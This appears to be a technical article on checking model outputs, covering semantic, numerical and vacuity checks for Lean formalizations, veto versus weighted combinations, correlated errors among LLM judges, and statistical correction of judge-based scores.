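The semantic check has two model-based parts. In the direct inspection, GPT-5.5 compares the original formula with the Lean statement and judges whether they agree. In the back-translation, Gemini 3.1 Pro receives only the Lean code, without its comments, and translates it into English. GPT-5.5 then compares the translation with the original. Because Gemini doesn't have the textbook, it is less likely to add a condition missing from the Lean statement.

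The numerical check computes both sides of a formula at sample points. One of the library's formulas is Γ(s)Γ(1 − s) = π / sin(πs), where Γ is the gamma function. At s = 1/2, both sides equal π, or about 3.14. If the Lean version had sin(πs/2) by mistake, the right side would be about 4.44 and the check would fail. Anyone can confirm such a failure by repeating the calculation. A pass is weaker evidence. If the Lean version covered only values of s between 0 and 1, it would pass at every point sampled from that range, even though the library's formula covers far more values. The check also can't handle most limits and infinite sums.

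The vacuity check looks for theorems whose hypotheses contradict each other, since any conclusion follows from such hypotheses, even a false one. It replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and recompiles the finished proof. If the proof still compiles, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses are contradictory. The check also flags statements that Lean can prove with a trivial command.

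A statement passes only if the semantic check finds it faithful and neither mechanical check fails.

### Formula 7.13.5

Formula 7.13.5 approximates the zeros of the Fresnel integral C(z), a function used in optics. It applies to the zeros x + iy with x and y both positive, which the library numbers by increasing absolute value. The Lean version assumed a list of all such zeros in which the real part x always increases.

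No such list exists. If x + iy is a zero, then so is its mirror image y + ix. There are zeros with y arbitrarily close to 0, so their mirror images have real parts arbitrarily close to 0. No zero therefore has the smallest real part, so the list cannot have a first entry.

The semantic check judged this statement faithful, as did every other method in the comparison, and Lean accepted the proof. Only the vacuity check found the contradiction. Copying the library's ordering alone wouldn't have fixed it, because mirrored zeros have the same absolute value, so the absolute values can't always increase either. The list would also have to include only one zero from each pair.

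The vacuity check depends on a proof that uses the contradiction. Mei and Douglas also planted impossible hypotheses in 20 statements. GPT-5.5 caught all 20, while the vacuity check caught none, probably because the altered statements had no finished proofs.

### Fewer errors accepted, more correct statements rejected

Mei and Douglas compared their method with GPT-5.5 alone on three labelled datasets: 471 statements from their own project, 351 graduate-level statements from Beyond Compilation and 367 undergraduate-level statements from ProofNet.

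| Dataset | Grader | Accepted statements that are wrong | Correct statements flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Own project | Three checks | 5 of 105 (4.8%) | 45.1% |
| Own project | GPT-5.5 alone | 28 of 178 (15.7%) | 17.6% |
| Beyond Compilation | Three checks | 3 of 154 (1.9%) | 38.4% |
| Beyond Compilation | GPT-5.5 alone | 10 of 227 (4.4%) | 11.4% |
| ProofNet | Three checks | 14 of 153 (9.2%) | 14.7% |
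| ProofNet | GPT-5.5 alone | 26 of 176 (14.8%) | 8.0% |

On the paper's own dataset, the three checks caught 23 more wrong statements than GPT-5.5 did, but flagged 50 more correct ones. The tradeoff was better on ProofNet, where they caught 12 more wrong statements and flagged 11 more correct ones. Strictness alone doesn't explain the low error rates. LeanScorer, which has a model grade each part of a statement separately, was strict enough to flag 54.4% of the correct statements in the first dataset, but 10.8% of the statements it accepted were still wrong.

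The result for Beyond Compilation overstates how often the checks flag correct statements, because some statements labeled correct have defects. The labels come from another model judge, GPT-5.2, and a statement counts as correct if that judge gave it at least 9 points. Experts reviewed the flagged statements labeled correct and found 61 real defects and 35 false alarms. Excluding those 61 lowers the share of correct statements flagged from 38% to about 19%. But the experts reviewed only flagged statements, so defective statements that all three checks missed can still count as correct.

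### How much the mechanical checks added

By the published labels, the additional model judgements caught about as many further wrong statements as the mechanical checks did, or more. GPT-5.5 alone caught 96 of the 106 wrong statements in Beyond Compilation, the semantic check caught 101, and all three checks together caught 102. On ProofNet, the semantic check caught five more than GPT-5.5 alone, and the mechanical checks added another three to seven, depending on which of the paper's tables is used.

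But these counts leave out the defects in statements labeled "correct". The semantic check found 27 of the 61 in Beyond Compilation, and the mechanical checks found the other 34. Most of those 34 were false claims in the original text that had been translated accurately into Lean. One claim implies that there is a constant C for which |z| ≤ C|z|² whenever |z| ≤ 1. No such constant exists, because C would have to be at least 1,000 at z = 0.001 and would grow without limit as z approaches zero. The judges correctly called the translation faithful, but the numerical check showed that the claim was false. Such a statement should be kept out of a library of theorems, but should perhaps be accepted in a benchmark of translation skill.

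The fall from 15.7% to 4.8% is a poor guide to what the method would gain on new errors, because the project's own data favours the mechanical checks. Of the 23 additional errors caught, 20 were in a group of 105 statements that came almost entirely from the project's error log, and the numerical or vacuity check had originally discovered 76 of the 100 logged errors. On the other 184 wrong statements, which were mostly planted errors, the three checks together caught 179 and GPT-5.5 alone caught 176.

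The mechanical checks did not help on RLM25, a set of 621 research-level statements without correctness labels. They added six flags to those from the semantic check, and all six were false alarms.

The numerical check did have a clear advantage on misprints. The team tested seven formulas that the library had printed wrongly, each in its printed and its corrected form. The numerical check rejected five printed versions and no corrected ones. GPT-5.5 flagged six printed versions and all seven corrected ones, so its verdicts couldn't show which version was right.

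### Vetoes, weighted averages and the order of checks

Mei and Douglas combine their checks with a veto, so any one check can block a statement. If the checks err independently, their combined rate of accepting wrong outputs is the product of their individual rates, so it falls quickly as checks are added. Their combined sensitivity, the share of correct outputs they accept, is also a product, so a veto rejects more correct outputs.

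The table applies this to judges with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, grading 50 correct and 50 wrong outputs.

| Graders that must all accept | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Accepted-error rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One judge | 45.0 | 15.0 | 25% |
| Two, independent errors | 40.5 | 4.5 | 10% |
| Three, independent errors | 36.5 | 1.4 | 4% |
| Two, errors correlated at 0.39 | 42.3 | 8.6 | 17% |
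| Two, identical errors | 45.0 | 15.0 | 25% |

A weighted average of scores lets a good result on one check make up for a bad result on another. Suppose the judge has a weight of 0.7, the numerical check has a weight of 0.3, and the pass mark is 0.6. A statement with full marks from the judge then passes even if the numerical check finds a counterexample.

Bayes' rule shows when a veto makes sense. For the judge in the table, an acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is correct by 0.90 / 0.30 = 3, and a rejection multiplies them by 0.10 / 0.70 = 1/7. If the odds start even and two independent judges disagree, the odds become 3/7, or a 30% chance that the output is correct. A valid counterexample multiplies the odds by zero, so no number of acceptances can outweigh it. A veto therefore suits checks that almost never fail a correct output. In Beyond Compilation, none of the numerical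 check's flags on statements labelled "correct" turned out to be a false alarm. On RLM25, however, four of its 12 flags were false alarms, which the team traced to errors in linking Lean functions to their numerical versions.

If every rejection is final, running the checks in sequence and stopping at the first rejection gives the same verdicts as running them all, but costs less. Usually the mechanical check is cheaper and should come first. For the Lean statements, the judge was cheaper because the numerical check made about 2.6 model calls per statement. The numerical check cost 20.4 cents per statement, compared with 3.6 cents for a direct verdict from GPT-5.5. At these average prices, running both on all 351 statements in Beyond Compilation would cost about $84. Running the numerical check only on the 227 that GPT-5.5 accepts would reduce the total to about $59.

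A check can also overturn a judge's rejection. The filter that Jin and Chen proposed for code review uses tests this way, and when Farrag reran it with hidden tests, it reversed 62 of 195 mistaken rejections. This raises sensitivity, but a wrong program that passes weak tests could also get through.

### Why a second judge may add little

The correlation of 0.39 in the table is a measured value. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people. The correlation between two judges' errors, averaged over all pairs, was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

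effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · correlation)

With k = 9, the judges equal 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. An unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would equal only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 independent votes.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would be expected to reach about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Giving more accurate judges more weight, or using a standard statistical method for combining votes, closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

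Some of these shared errors may be reasonable answers to unclear questions, because Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagreed on. But nine judges also counted for only about two independent votes on the answer pairs in RewardBench.

Graders that work in different ways are less likely to make the same errors. Two models that read formula 7.13.5 can easily miss the same unfamiliar property of its zeros, but checking whether the proof compiles with a different conclusion requires no knowledge of Fresnel integrals.

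### Judges that can run code

A judge can also use a mechanical check as a tool. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a judge that can search the web and run code. It first assesses whether a tool would help, and if not, uses an ordinary judge instead.

The tool helped most on 310 hard contest problems, each with a correct reference solution and a failing program by GPT-4. With one widely used judging prompt, it raised accuracy from 38% to 72%. Part of this gain came from removing the ordinary judges' bias toward GPT-4's programs, which had made them less accurate than guessing. Self-preference may have caused this bias.

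Running code lowered accuracy by up to nine percentage points on easy programming tasks, where ordinary judges based on GPT-4-class models were already right more than 97% of the time. On 116 hard arithmetic word problems, a judge with tools was right about 56% of the time, and an ordinary judge with a detailed prompt did better. A judge that writes its own tests can misread the task and test for the wrong thing. In 18 of 30 failures that Findeis and colleagues inspected, the judge was wrong both with and without tools.

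These judges were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models with no special training in using the tools. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter judge to run code while it reasons. This judge beat strong reasoning judges by up to 6.4% when scoring single answers and 7.7% when comparing pairs.

Another option is to run the tests separately and show the judge the results. Farrag cites two studies with different outcomes. In one, two of six models judged every patch correctly after seeing the official test results. In the other, telling two judges that all tests had passed made no significant difference.

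### Correcting an average score

A developer who needs only a model's average score can correct for the judge's errors without finding each one. To do this, the developer adds the judge's specificity to the reported rate, subtracts 1 and divides the result by Youden's J.

As a judge of redrawn charts, Gemini 3 Pro has a sensitivity of 93.6% and a specificity of 57.9%. If 20% of a system's charts are correct, the judge accepts 93.6% of those and 42.1% of the rest, so its overall acceptance rate is 0.20 × 0.936 + 0.80 × 0.421 = 52.4%. The correction gives (0.524 + 0.579 − 1) / (0.936 + 0.579 − 1) = 20%.

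In practice, the judge's error rates are estimated from a sample that people have labelled, and dividing by 0.515 nearly doubles any sampling error. By the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use, with a sample of 100 correct and 100 wrong charts, an estimate of 20% would have a margin of about 15 points either way. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 1,800 labelled charts. People could get the same five-point margin without the judge by labelling 250 randomly chosen charts from the system.

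Lee and colleagues give a more encouraging example, in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than ten points wide. But the judge in that example has a specificity of 70% and reports a score of 30%, so the corrected score is exactly zero, and the method cuts off the part of the interval below zero. They also show how to use fewer labels by collecting more for whichever group of examples, correct or wrong, contributes more uncertainty.

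For a judge this weak, the correction saves work only if the same labels serve for many systems. An alternative is to label some of the new system's own outputs and use the judge to refine the result, as in a method called PPI++:

estimate = share correct among labelled outputs + λ · (judge's rate on the other outputs − judge's rate on labelled outputs)

The method makes λ small when the judge is weak, so it does little harm, though it may not help much either. In the chart example, the judge would reduce the number of labels needed by only about a sixth.

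### When the error rates change

The correction fails if the labels are wrong or if the judge's error rates on the new outputs differ from those on the labelled ones. On the biology questions that Fiedler studied, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49 that excluded the true difference.

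Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, which is too wide to be useful. PPI++ at least put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends checking how much the judge's Youden's J differs between the models before applying the same error rates to both. This check isn't always enough. On maths questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in J was within the margin of error, yet the shared correction still put Gemma clearly behind.

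*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) found the same problem with coding agents, even between successive versions of the same product. Three judges graded patches for 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with test results as ground truth. Over 20 pairs of versions, correcting the new version's score with error rates measured on the old one increased the error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

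The paper's formulas show how a correction can make a comparison less accurate. Suppose a judge has a J of 0.5, the new version is actually four points better, and changes in the judge's error rates add three points to the new version's reported score. The uncorrected comparison shows a gain of 0.5 × 4 + 3 = 5 points, which is only one point too high because the two distortions partly cancel. The correction divides this by 0.5 and gives a gain of ten points, which is six points too high.

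Li also found that judges accepted more of the failed patches when a stronger agent had written them. In a follow-up with eight agent configurations, the rank correlation between an agent's ability and the share of its failed patches that judges accepted was 0.94. Stronger agents may make mistakes that are harder to see. Some of SWE-bench Verified's tests also reject correct fixes, and stronger agents may write more of these fixes, in which case the judges were sometimes right to accept a failed patch. People have not yet reviewed the patches to check either explanation.

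### The Singapore study of over-agreeable judges

*Beyond Consensus*, the National University of Singapore study in which model judges missed most of the invalid programming feedback, compared several ways to combine and correct the judges' verdicts. Fourteen models each wrote feedback on the 366 faulty student programs, and each model judged all the feedback. People labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 92% of it valid.

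*Beyond Consensus* first tried a majority vote, which rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting anything that at least four of the 14 judges called invalid raised this to 30.9%, while still accepting 95.5% of the valid feedback. No voting rule could have caught all the invalid feedback, because all 14 judges missed the same 26% of it. Rejecting anything that even one judge called invalid would have caught up to 74% of the invalid feedback, but it could also have rejected up to 42% of the valid feedback, because all 14 judges correctly recognised only 58% of it.

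The four-vote rule estimated each model's share of valid feedback to within 2.8 points, even though it missed more than two thirds of the invalid items, because the valid items it rejected largely offset the invalid ones it accepted. If 92.5% of the feedback is valid, the rule accepts 88.3% of all items correctly and 5.2% wrongly, so its estimate is 93.5%, one point too high. However, 5.5% of the accepted feedback a student receives is still invalid, compared with 7.5% without a filter.

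The team's regression estimates every model's share of valid feedback together with every judge's sensitivity and specificity. It fits these 42 unknowns to the 196 (14 × 14) observed acceptance rates and the human labels. Without labels, the error was as high as 15.8 points. With labels for five models, the average error on the sixth was 1.2 points.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because five of the six models had between 92.8% and 95.4% valid feedback. Guessing each model's rate as the average of the other five would have been off by 2.3 points on average. The comparison with the four-vote rule also seems uneven, because 2.8 points is that rule's largest error across the six models. Like the simpler correction, the regression assumes that each judge has the same error rates for every model.

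### What each kind of check costs

The figures below come from different tasks, so they show only rough orders of magnitude.

| Check | Cost per output | Main work beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Inexpensive judge, one criterion on one text | 0.04 to 0.4 cents | Writing the criterion |
| GPT-5.5 inspecting a Lean statement | 3.6 cents, 14 seconds | Writing the prompt |
| Back-translation by two models | 6.5 cents, 29 seconds | Writing two prompts |
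| Numerical check of a Lean statement | 20.4 cents, 77 seconds | Linking each function to its numerical version |
| Vacuity check of a Lean statement | Computer time only | For the full check, a finished proof |
| Running a project's tests | Computer time only | Building the environment and tests, over 40 hours per task for FrontierCode |
| Checking a finished proof in SWE-Proof | 6 to 26 seconds of computing | Writing the specification and the proof |
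| A person labelling one item of feedback | About 2.4 minutes | Agreeing on categories |

The last row comes from the Singapore study, where labelling about 5,060 items took an estimated 200 hours. At $30 an hour, each label would cost about $1.20, or 33 times as much as a verdict from GPT-5.5 on a Lean statement.

Strict checks also create review work, because they flag some correct outputs. In Mei and Douglas's own data, 82 of 182 statements were correct but flagged. Other agents in their project first examine the flagged statements and make simple fixes, and every changed statement goes through the checks again. People handle the remaining cases, including misprints in the library, where the correct formula can fail because it differs from the printed one.
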